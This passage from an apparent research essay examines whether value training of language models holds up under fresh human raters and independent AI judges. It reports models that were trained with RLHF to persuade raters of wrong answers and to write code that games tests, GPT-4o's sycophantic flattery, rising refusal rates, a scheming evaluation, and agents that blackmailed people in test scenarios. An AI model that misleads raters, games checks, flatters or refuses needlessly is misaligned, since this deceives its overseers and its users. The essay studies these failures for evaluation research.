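A 2-point lead predicts an 88% win rate. If the win rate among crowdworkers were only 73%, that would imply a 1-point lead, half the predicted gain.

The crowdworkers' ratings of the snapshots did improve, but by much less than the reward model predicted. When Bai and colleagues had the reward model score the crowdworkers' actual conversations, its predictions fell considerably. During training, the policy had written only the last reply in conversations begun by other models, while in the live test the snapshots wrote every reply. A good part of the gap between the reward model and the crowdworkers therefore came from the change in conversations rather than a difference in judgment.

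These judgments were new, but the crowdworkers who made them seem to have come from the pool that labeled the training data. At one stage, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of that data. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on about 63% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. They also often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. A policy trained on such choices could learn to invent links, and new crowdworkers who didn't click on them would reward it too.

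### Persuasive wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept a policy's wrong answers before and after it is trained on human feedback or an imitation of it. In the reading task, a policy built on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Several other readers, with no time limit, had already determined the correct answers.

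The researchers trained one reading policy against a reward model fitted to human verdicts on similar arguments. They trained another against a general reward model fitted to visitors' choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. In the programming task, the policy was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

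The raters did not know whether a policy had written an answer before or after training. Training barely improved the policies' accuracy, but the raters approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often afterward.

| Task and reward | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
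| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

With the task-specific reward model, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. But they were poor gold graders from the start. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take most people about 15 minutes to read.

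The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort doesn't explain the decline. After training, the reading policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often, and the programming policy wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting policy's program.

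The students were not entirely fresh raters, because the policy had already been trained on a programming reward that imitated their grading. A pilot study had found that the students relied on two or three simple tests per program, and Wen and colleagues modeled the reward on this habit.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the setup produced much of the effect. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to settle the answer. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. A policy trained this way can learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, their policy chose the same answer letter about 98%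 of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was a deliberate part of the design. Chandna and colleagues corrected only this setting and did not repeat the human study.

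The reply seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead people, but not the evidence about the raters. The policies in the reading task could seldom know the answer, and training rewarded them for persuasive arguments. Raters who had supplied none of the labels then accepted more of the policies' mistakes. Zhou's results with AI judges follow the same pattern, since a judge's leniency inflates the pass rate most when the policy is usually wrong. Human raters would face the same problem on a truthfulness test made up of questions whose answers the policy doesn't know.

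### Users and expert testers

In April 2025, different groups of people gave OpenAI conflicting verdicts on an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

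Before launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of the experienced model designers who talk to each new OpenAI model said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. They did not name sycophancy, and the launch process did not test for it. OpenAI acted on the users' response and finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

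The users in the live comparison were new to the model, but OpenAI measured their reaction partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, this raises both the training score and the test score. It is a shared error, as with AI judges, and recruiting more users would not have exposed it. The designers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI's Model Spec says it should.

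*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement, adds that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An immediate rating can show that a user enjoyed a flattering answer, but not whether a month of such answers would leave them worse off.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative warnings, even when user tests look good. That seems right for this case, but the company doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they usually feel uneasy about harmless updates too, their unease is weak evidence that any particular update is harmful.

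### What an average rating hides

In its first statement, OpenAI also points out that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and that no single default can suit them all. An average rating can hide this. Suppose a change in how a policy discusses religion raises its fairness rating by 0.2 among 70% of raters and lowers it by 0.2 among the rest. The average rises by 0.08, so the policy looks fairer even though 30% of raters find it less fair.

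Agreement rates conceal it too. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two answers, two raters picked at random agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

The InstructGPT labelers' 72.6% agreement rate could mean that they split about 84 to 16 on every pair of answers, or that they all agreed on 45% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. In the first case, if the 16% are always the same people, the disagreement is a stable difference in values, and averaging overrules that minority every time. In the second case, most of the disagreement is noise, and averaging is the right way to remove it.

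A developer can tell these cases apart by having some raters judge the same pairs again a few weeks later. Raters who are guessing will contradict themselves more often than raters with a settled view. The developer can then report scores separately for groups of raters to show who gained and who lost. People can disagree even about a simple value, as when the volunteers who judged kindness for *EigenBench* disagreed more with one another than with the models.

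Experts, crowdworkers and users also answer different questions. A crowdworker says which of two replies looks better after a short read, and a user says whether an answer was welcome. An expert can say whether it was correct or followed a written standard. Ratings also depend on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore prefer one answer for training and the other for testing.

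Expert verdicts are clearly worth having in medicine, but the experts who checked Mahmoud and colleagues' judges did not grade the trained policies' answers. Ansari and colleagues found that when an answer to a physician's question was twice as long, AI judges tended to rank it 1.31 places higher out of eight. Longer answers may be more complete, or the judges may simply favor length. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so we don't yet know which explanation is right.

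### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

People can rate a few hundred answers, and an AI judge can score many thousands. Statistical methods combine the two. Landesberg and Narayan let their curve $f$, which predicts a human rating $Y$ from the judge's score $S$, only rise or stay level, so a higher judge score never predicts a lower rating. Their preferred version also takes answer length into account, because judges often overrate long answers. The estimated average rating of a policy is then

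$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(S_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in L}\big(Y_i - f(S_i)\big),$$

where the judge scores $n$ answers and people rate a random subset $L$ of $m$ of them. The second term is the average error of the predictions on the answers that people rated. For those answers, $f$ comes from a fit that left them out, so it can't simply reproduce their ratings.

Suppose the judge scores 2,000 answers, and the corrected scores average 0.70. People rate 100 of these answers, and their ratings average 0.08 below the corrected scores for the same answers. The estimated average human rating for all 2,000 answers is then 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62.

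In Landesberg and Narayan's test on five models, trusted labels for 5% of the answers were enough to rank two models correctly 99% of the time, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labeling every answer. The 95% confidence intervals computed from the judge's raw scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The trusted labels came from GPT-5 instead of human raters, so the test shows that the statistical method works but not that people's ratings are easy to predict.

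As in Li's coding data, a correction fitted to old answers can fail on new ones, even if the prompts stay the same. Suppose that, before training, answers with a judge score of 0.8 get an average human rating of 0.75. The policy then learns to add headings, and many of its mediocre answers now get 0.8 from the judge, while people rate them 0.5. The old correction overrates these answers by 0.25, and only human ratings of the trained policy's answers can show the error.

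An average error of zero doesn't rule out bias either. If the judge overrates answers to conservative users by 0.1 and underrates answers to liberal users by 0.1, the errors cancel in a balanced sample, and a fairness test misses the kind of fault it should detect. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the errors separately at different predicted ratings. For a trained value, checking them by topic and by user group seems at least as important.

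In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a system learns from human annotations which AI judges to combine, but what it learns carries over unevenly to new data. On one collection of summaries that it had not learned from, the system matched the human ranking better than a fixed jury did (0.70 against 0.64, where 1 means the same order). On another, it did worse (0.63 against 0.68).

Other methods differ in how they use the human sample. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) treats a judge's scores as an ordering, because the step from 6 to 7 need not equal the step from 7 to 8. *DIAL* (2026) combines comparisons from 21 AI judges with human samples as small as 60. With the fewest human comparisons, a standard estimate from them alone doesn't exist, typically because some model has won or lost every comparison. Adding the judges' verdicts makes an estimate possible, but also brings in any errors the judges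 share.

### Right on average, wrong on the choice

Correcting a judge's average score doesn't make the judge better at choosing between answers. A correction curve that only rises can't reverse the order of two answers, so if the judge scores the worse answer higher, the corrected scores won't put the better one ahead.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge can be much worse at ranking answers to the same prompt than its overall correlation with reference scores suggests. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with stored reference scores. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts in overall answer quality. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Picking GPT-5's highest-scored answer achieved 21% of the improvement over random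 picks that perfect picks would have achieved.

Ties caused much of the trouble, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking GPT-5 directly which answer was better raised the share from 21% to 61%. Landesberg studied a single round of selection, not training. But GRPO also learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt, so a developer who validates a training judge against people should measure agreement within prompts.

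### When a human check is worth its cost

The formula for $\hat V$ also shows how many human ratings a judge can save. The variance of the estimate is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{m}.$$

Judge scores are easy to collect, so $n$ can be large, and the second term dominates. If the predictions correlate at $r$ with the human ratings, that term is $1-r^2$ times what it would be without a judge. For the same precision, a developer needs 64% fewer human ratings when $r = 0.8$, but only 22% fewer when $r = 0.47$.

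A developer needs about 800 comparisons to reliably detect that raters prefer the trained policy 55% of the time rather than 50%. Wen and colleagues paid at most $3 for a three-minute judgment in the reading task, so 800 judgments would cost up to $2,400. That is too much to spend at every checkpoint but little compared with the cost of training a large model. It therefore makes sense to use AI judges throughout and add human raters for the starting policy, the checkpoint where the held-out judge's score peaks, and the final policy.

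Fresh human raters are worth paying for when AI judges disagree about the trained policy, when those judges might share the same preferences, or when the value depends on how people experience an answer, as with warmth or respect. They are a waste of money for anything a program can check, such as whether a link works. Their ratings can mislead when they lack the time or knowledge to spot the likely mistakes. For finding hidden factual errors, one specialist with an hour and the sources is more useful than twenty people with three minutes each. Disputes about fairness need many raters from groups that are likely to disagree.

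## Does value training hold up under graders it was not trained on?

Anthropic found an early case of overfitted values by reading what its models wrote. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how its researchers tried to train a harmless model without human labels for harmlessness. They wrote 16 principles and had a language model compare pairs of replies under one principle at a time. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then trained policies against it.

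With too much training, the policies could become overly harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, or add the same reassurance to most of their replies. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea and then added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The user had not asked for reassurance, though it might comfort someone in distress.

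The researchers illustrate the problem with sample replies, and they also judged their remedies by reading replies. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help, and so did softer labels. When the labeling model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the policies learned to give more extreme replies. The researchers therefore limited these labels to between 40% and 60%. A 99% preference for a reply then became 60%, which probably reduced the reward for increasingly emphatic displays of virtue.

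A held-out grader of harmfulness could easily have missed the stock reassurance, because telling people they are valued is not harmful. Anthropic had such a grader, a model trained to predict how crowdworkers would rate their own success at drawing out harmful content. According to its scores, the constitutional policies kept becoming less harmful during training.

The same grader also gave steadily better scores to an older kind of policy, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But harmlessness ratings of this policy by crowdworkers from a new vendor fell late in training. The researchers suspect that the policy had become increasingly evasive. Its reward model was trained on labels from workers who were asked only for the more harmless reply, while the new workers were told to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were harmless. Much of the decline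 may therefore come from the change in instructions, and only some of it from overfitting to the old raters.

### Fifteen traits in 5% of the training

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested trained values on a much larger scale at OpenAI in 2026. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown) and a form of fairness judged by whether a standard would still look fair if the parties swapped places. A language model wrote conversations for each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. The conversations involve competing values, conflicting interests or uncertain facts, so neither plain helpfulness nor a blanket refusal is enough. Each conversation has its own criteria, like those in the turmeric example.

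These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was ordinary training data. A baseline model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the first model scored 0.607. The first model scored higher on all seven traits, with gains ranging from 0.144 for showing its assumptions and uncertainty to 0.237 for resisting decisions based on prestige or dominance.

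That test used new prompts of the same kind, with criteria written in the same way, so it provides little evidence about overfitting to a grader. The researchers therefore also ran 53 independently built evaluations, some from OpenAI and others from outside researchers, covering deception, cheating on programming tasks, health advice and other topics. The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, the trained model was significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

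A model might also behave better only because it recognizes a test. To check this, the researchers looked separately at the 16 of the 53 evaluations whose prompts come from real use of OpenAI's products. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. The overall average implies that scores on the other 37 rose by about 11.5 points on average. The baseline may have had less room to improve on everyday prompts, or the artificial tests may overstate the effect of training.

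### Controls for topic and reward

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained three more models to find out where the gains came from, replacing the same 5% of ordinary data with something different in each.

| Replacement data | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Health conversations only, with rewards for beneficial behavior | 17 of 19 non-health evaluations improved, and the average gain was 11.3 points |
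| All domains except health and science | Health and mental-health evaluations improved about as much as with the full data |
| The full set of conversations, with rewards for general helpfulness | No significant improvement on any of 10 evaluations |

The health-only model provides the best evidence that the training carries over to new subjects. One evaluation gives models programming tasks that cannot be solved honestly and checks whether they cheat. The baseline scored 0.136 and the health-only model 0.400, where a higher score means less cheating. A trick for pleasing a grader of medical answers probably wouldn't raise this score, but a generally cautious manner might, and caution could carry over from medicine to programming as easily as honesty does.

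The general-helpfulness run shows that the conversations alone were not enough. Rewarding the traits on the same conversations led to significant improvement on seven of the 10 evaluations. If one model graded both runs, the difference between them also counts against some simple kinds of overfitting. For example, if that model overrated headings whatever its criteria, both policies would have learned to write headings, and both should have gained on any evaluation whose grader also overrated them.

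### How much of the gain is refusal?

A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. Across the alignment evaluations, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% for the baseline to 23.9% for the trained model. In everyday conversations, it rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. It rose most, from 7% to 40%, in an evaluation of users' emotional reliance on the model.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared the two models only on prompts that neither had refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average. But seven of the 20 measure the trained traits themselves, and the average gain was 0.199 on those seven and 0.061 on the other 13.

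On some of those 13 the gain almost disappeared. It was 0.016 for compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec and 0.002 for an evaluation of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a goal that conflicts with instructions. Over all prompts in the scheming evaluation, misaligned behavior had fallen from 68.0% to 39.4%, so most of that improvement seems to come from prompts that at least one of the models refused. Declining may well be the right response to an invitation to scheme, but learning when to decline doesn't necessarily make a model more honest when it does answer.

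The researchers also tested whether instructions could make the models behave badly. On five health and mental-health evaluations, an instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144 and the trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models improved by similar amounts when told to act as a careful adviser. The trained behavior is thus harder to undo with a harmful instruction, so the model is unlikely to have learned only a few phrases.

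### New tasks and new graders at once

The paper and its appendices don't name the models that graded the training answers or the evaluations. The evaluations use different grading procedures, and some health evaluations use criteria written by physicians, so the gains held up on new tasks, new criteria and probably some new graders. The trained model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations, which would be unlikely if it had only learned a narrow trick that raised one grader's scores.

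This is still different from having judges from several model families score the same set of answers. When everything changes at once, we can't tell how much of the original gain would appear only under the training grader. The evaluation graders may also favor the same kinds of answers as the training grader, especially if many of them are OpenAI models.

Two of the paper's sample conversations show why this matters. In the first, a user wants an encyclopedia paragraph that presents a hospital explosion as a confirmed airstrike, although the only sources are local videos and activists' statements. The baseline adds details such as a circular crater several meters wide. The trained model calls the airstrike an allegation and says that other causes remain possible. Almost any competent judge of truthfulness should prefer the trained model's answer.

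In the other conversation, a user gets itchy, watery eyes every spring and asks for a definite answer about the cause. The baseline answers that it is classic hay fever. The trained model says the pattern fits hay fever best but that it can't diagnose the user for certain online. One judge may reward the caution, while another may treat it as a needless hedge on a simple question. If the training grader and most of the evaluation graders reward hedges, a policy that hedges more will score higher in many subjects.

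OpenAI probably already has both models' answers to the seven-trait test, so it could check this by having judges from Anthropic and Google score them on the same criteria. If the outside judges measured a gain of 0.15 on a comparable scale, about three quarters of the original 0.201 gain would have remained. If they measured 0.05, the original gain would need a different explanation, even though scores on 44 other evaluations had improved.

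Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that the wide improvement reflects shared tendencies behind many kinds of good behavior. They compared 33 evaluations across 13 OpenAI models and found that the scores tended to rise and fall together, but only weakly (average rank correlation 0.107). One underlying factor explained 28.2% of the variation, more than chance would produce. Shared tendencies in the models could cause this pattern, but so could shared graders, because the biases of a model that grades several evaluations will push their scores in the same direction.

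### Character training

Some developers train a whole character instead of separate traits. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of this method in *Open Character Training*. They wrote 11 constitutions, each with about ten first-person statements. The personas include a humorous one, a loving one, a deliberately malicious one, and a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths for humanity's good. They trained each persona into three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

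A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, first answered many prompts while following a constitution, and the small model answered the same prompts without the constitution. Maiya and colleagues then trained the small model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), always treating GLM's answer as the preferred one. DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. Finally, the small model wrote reflections on its own character and held conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on 12,000 of these texts.

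The personas lasted when the researchers tried to make the models drop them. To measure this, the researchers trained a small classifier to identify which of the 11 personas had written an answer. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model had to continue after the user said "Tell me more". On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier's score for Llama was 0.95 after the full training and 0.79 after the first stage alone, and the scores for Qwen were 0.86 and 0.66.

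This classifier is not a language model judge, so it doesn't apply GLM's standards for good answers. But it was trained on answers from these same methods, and it only has to recognize a persona. It could identify the loving persona from frequent endearments, even if the advice showed no care for the user.

For coherence, GLM was both the judge and the teacher. 89% of the time, it preferred the fully trained Llama model's answers to those of a Llama model that only had the constitution in its instructions. The figure was 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma, which is too close to an even split to count as a difference. *Preference Leakage* found that teachers often overrate models trained on their answers, and in these comparisons only the fully trained model had learned from GLM. The comparison with models that had completed only the first stage of training is more convincing, because both models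 had learned from GLM. The fully trained models still won between 75% and 88% of the time.

The researchers also used GLM to measure how each model's preferences had changed. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen, and GLM guessed the choice from the reply. From 25,000 such choices they ranked about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, suggesting that their preferences, as judged by GLM, had become more alike. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a model as judge may introduce bias and circularity, and they recommend human raters and replication with other judges.

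Maiya and colleagues scored TruthfulQA without a judge, using the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers. The flourishing persona should tell hard truths, but its Qwen version scored 47.9%, down from 54.7% before training. The loving Qwen model also lost about 7 points, and the flourishing Llama model lost 3, while the Gemma models with these personas gained slightly. Maiya and colleagues regard only the malicious persona's losses as notable, but the Qwen result suggests that a model can learn a candid manner while becoming worse at rejecting common falsehoods.

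### What else changed

*Side Effects of Character Training*, a 2026 study, partly answers the call for other judges. It scored each of the 11 Qwen models with trained personas against every constitution, using the trust-weighted method of *EigenBench*. In each run, 15 models answered moral dilemmas and judged one another: the 11 trained models, the untrained Qwen model, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GLM, the teacher model, was not among them, so its preferences no longer decided the result.

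The scores use a scale like that of chess ratings. A model that scores $G$ points more than the untrained model has a share of the judges' trust $10^{G/400}$ times as large as the untrained model's.

| Trained trait | Gain on that trait's constitution | Trust relative to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +241 | 4.0 times |
| Humor | +226 | 3.7 times |
| Mathematical style | +223 | 3.6 times |
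| Misalignment | +115 | 1.9 times |
| Goodness | +15 | 1.1 times |

The average gain across all 11 traits was 156 points, so most of the training worked by these judges' standards too. The weak result for goodness, which appears to be the flourishing persona under another name, matters most for value training. The researchers think Qwen had little left to gain because its developers had already trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training on any of the other ten constitutions, including the loving one, lowered the goodness score. In snapshots from the loving model's training, the loving score rises early while the goodness score falls, so a developer who tracked only the loving score would have missed the drop in goodness.

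Training for sarcasm had a side effect. The sarcastic model scored 140 points above the untrained model on the misalignment constitution, and higher than the model trained to be misaligned. The researchers see this as a harmless-looking trait that leads to harmful behavior, but one of their examples can be read differently. When asked whether an AI that runs a city's traffic signals should hide its growing powers from officials, the sarcastic model begins with "Oh yes!" and then ridicules the idea of becoming an "autonomous traffic dictator". If the answer is ironic, it condemns the deception.

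The misalignment constitution also includes taking quiet pleasure in causing people discomfort or confusion. A mocking answer can meet that criterion even if its advice is sound. Part of the link between sarcasm and misalignment may therefore come from how the judges read irony or how the constitution defines misalignment. Human raters could help separate these two explanations by marking each answer's tone and advice.

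When the researchers put the sarcasm constitution in the untrained model's instructions instead, the link did not appear. They report that the judges treated that model's sarcasm as an obvious performance. Unexpectedly, the model with the misalignment constitution in its instructions scored higher on goodness than the model without instructions, because it often rejected the harmful course of action and explained why.

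The 15 judges are also less independent than their number suggests. Twelve are versions of the same Qwen model, and 11 of those are the trained models being scored. The researchers concede that giving high-scoring judges extra weight may not work for misalignment, since a badly misaligned model may not follow the judging instructions. Publishing the scores from Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini separately would provide a cleaner test.

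A replication in the same study is more encouraging. Earlier research had found that models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice became misaligned well beyond those subjects, but that finding relied on GPT-4o's grading of answers to only eight questions. In the new test, the models judged one another on 100 dilemmas, and all three fine-tuned models again scored as more misaligned than their starting model. Because the result held with different judges and questions, it is unlikely to be an artifact of GPT-4o's grading.

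### When the grader can read the specification

In OpenAI's 2024 work on deliberative alignment, the same reward model filtered the fine-tuning data and later provided rewards during reinforcement learning. This reward model had access to the company's safety policies. To produce the data, a model answered safety prompts with the relevant policies in its instructions, reasoning about them before each answer. After the reward model filtered these examples, OpenAI removed the policies from the instructions and fine-tuned a model on the remaining examples, so that it learned to recall the policies by itself.

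The same grader influenced the model twice, first by filtering its training examples and then by scoring its answers during reinforcement learning. If the grader overrated answers that mention a policy by name, the filter would keep too many of them, and reinforcement learning would reinforce the habit. OpenAI compared the resulting model, o1, with GPT-4o and with models from Anthropic and Google. On outside benchmarks, o1 was better both at resisting attempts to get around its safety rules and at answering harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

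Using both kinds of test is a sensible protection, because a policy that had learned only to refuse would do well on the first and badly on the second. OpenAI computed its error bars from 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the data. These bars show how much the scores depend on the particular sample, but they would be just as narrow if the grader made the same mistake every time.

A training grader from the policy's own family may also pass hidden traits to the policy through its scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested for this effect using a judge model that scored a student model. When the judge and the student were the same model, the average effect across 46 settings was small but measurable, at about 0.016 on the study's scale. With judges from another family, it was about 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. A rubric would not reveal such a trait, and a held-out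 judge from the same family might share it.

Anthropic has since proposed teaching the specification before this training begins, in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning called model spec midtraining. This stage trains the model on a large collection of synthetic documents that discuss what the specification says and why. Anthropic argues that example answers leave the intended lesson unclear. For instance, a model trained on an example of an assistant refusing to reveal a password could learn to protect private information or merely to refuse requests about passwords. Documents that explain the rule should make the first lesson more likely.

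No grader scores the model while it reads, so this stage can't overfit it to a judge's rewards. But it could still teach the model to sound like the specification, and a judge given the same document may then give credit for familiar phrases. A developer could have a second judge grade the same answers from a short plain-language statement of the value. Where the task allows it, recording what the model does is safer still. Anthropic mentions test scenarios in which AI agents blackmailed people or leaked company information, and a program can check whether an agent in such a scenario sent the message.

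### Using another developer's judge

Several research groups have repeated their grading with judges from other developers, but most were comparing finished models. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) ranked 12 models on safety and behavioral specifications. Judges from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek produced closely matching rankings. Claude Haiku 4.5 differed on a few models, such as a Qwen model that it rated higher for safety. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against published specifications and averaged the verdicts of three judges. The judges' separate scores would be more useful for testing overfitting.

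The closest match to a held-out test of trained character comes from role-play. *ArcANE* (2026) tests whether models that play characters from novels stay true to them at the right point in the story. Its main judge was a DeepSeek model. Three other judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, scored a sample of 300 cases drawn equally from four combinations of model and prompting method. All four judges ranked the same combination first, and it used a model the researchers had trained with DPO. They also all ranked an ordinary Qwen model with a basic prompt last.

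The DeepSeek judge's scores correlated at 0.81 or higher with those of Opus and GPT-5.5, whose scores correlated at 0.92 with each other. This is good evidence that the winner's lead did not depend on the DeepSeek judge. It doesn't show how much the training contributed, because the first and last combinations differed in their prompts as well as their models. Measuring the effect of training would require the judges to compare the trained and untrained models under the same prompt.

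Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade answers in its even-handedness test, but the test included no answers from Claude before the training. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report having another developer's judge regrade their trained model's answers, and Maiya and colleagues leave this to future work. These examples are too few to show how common such regrading is, and developers may also regrade answers without publishing the results.
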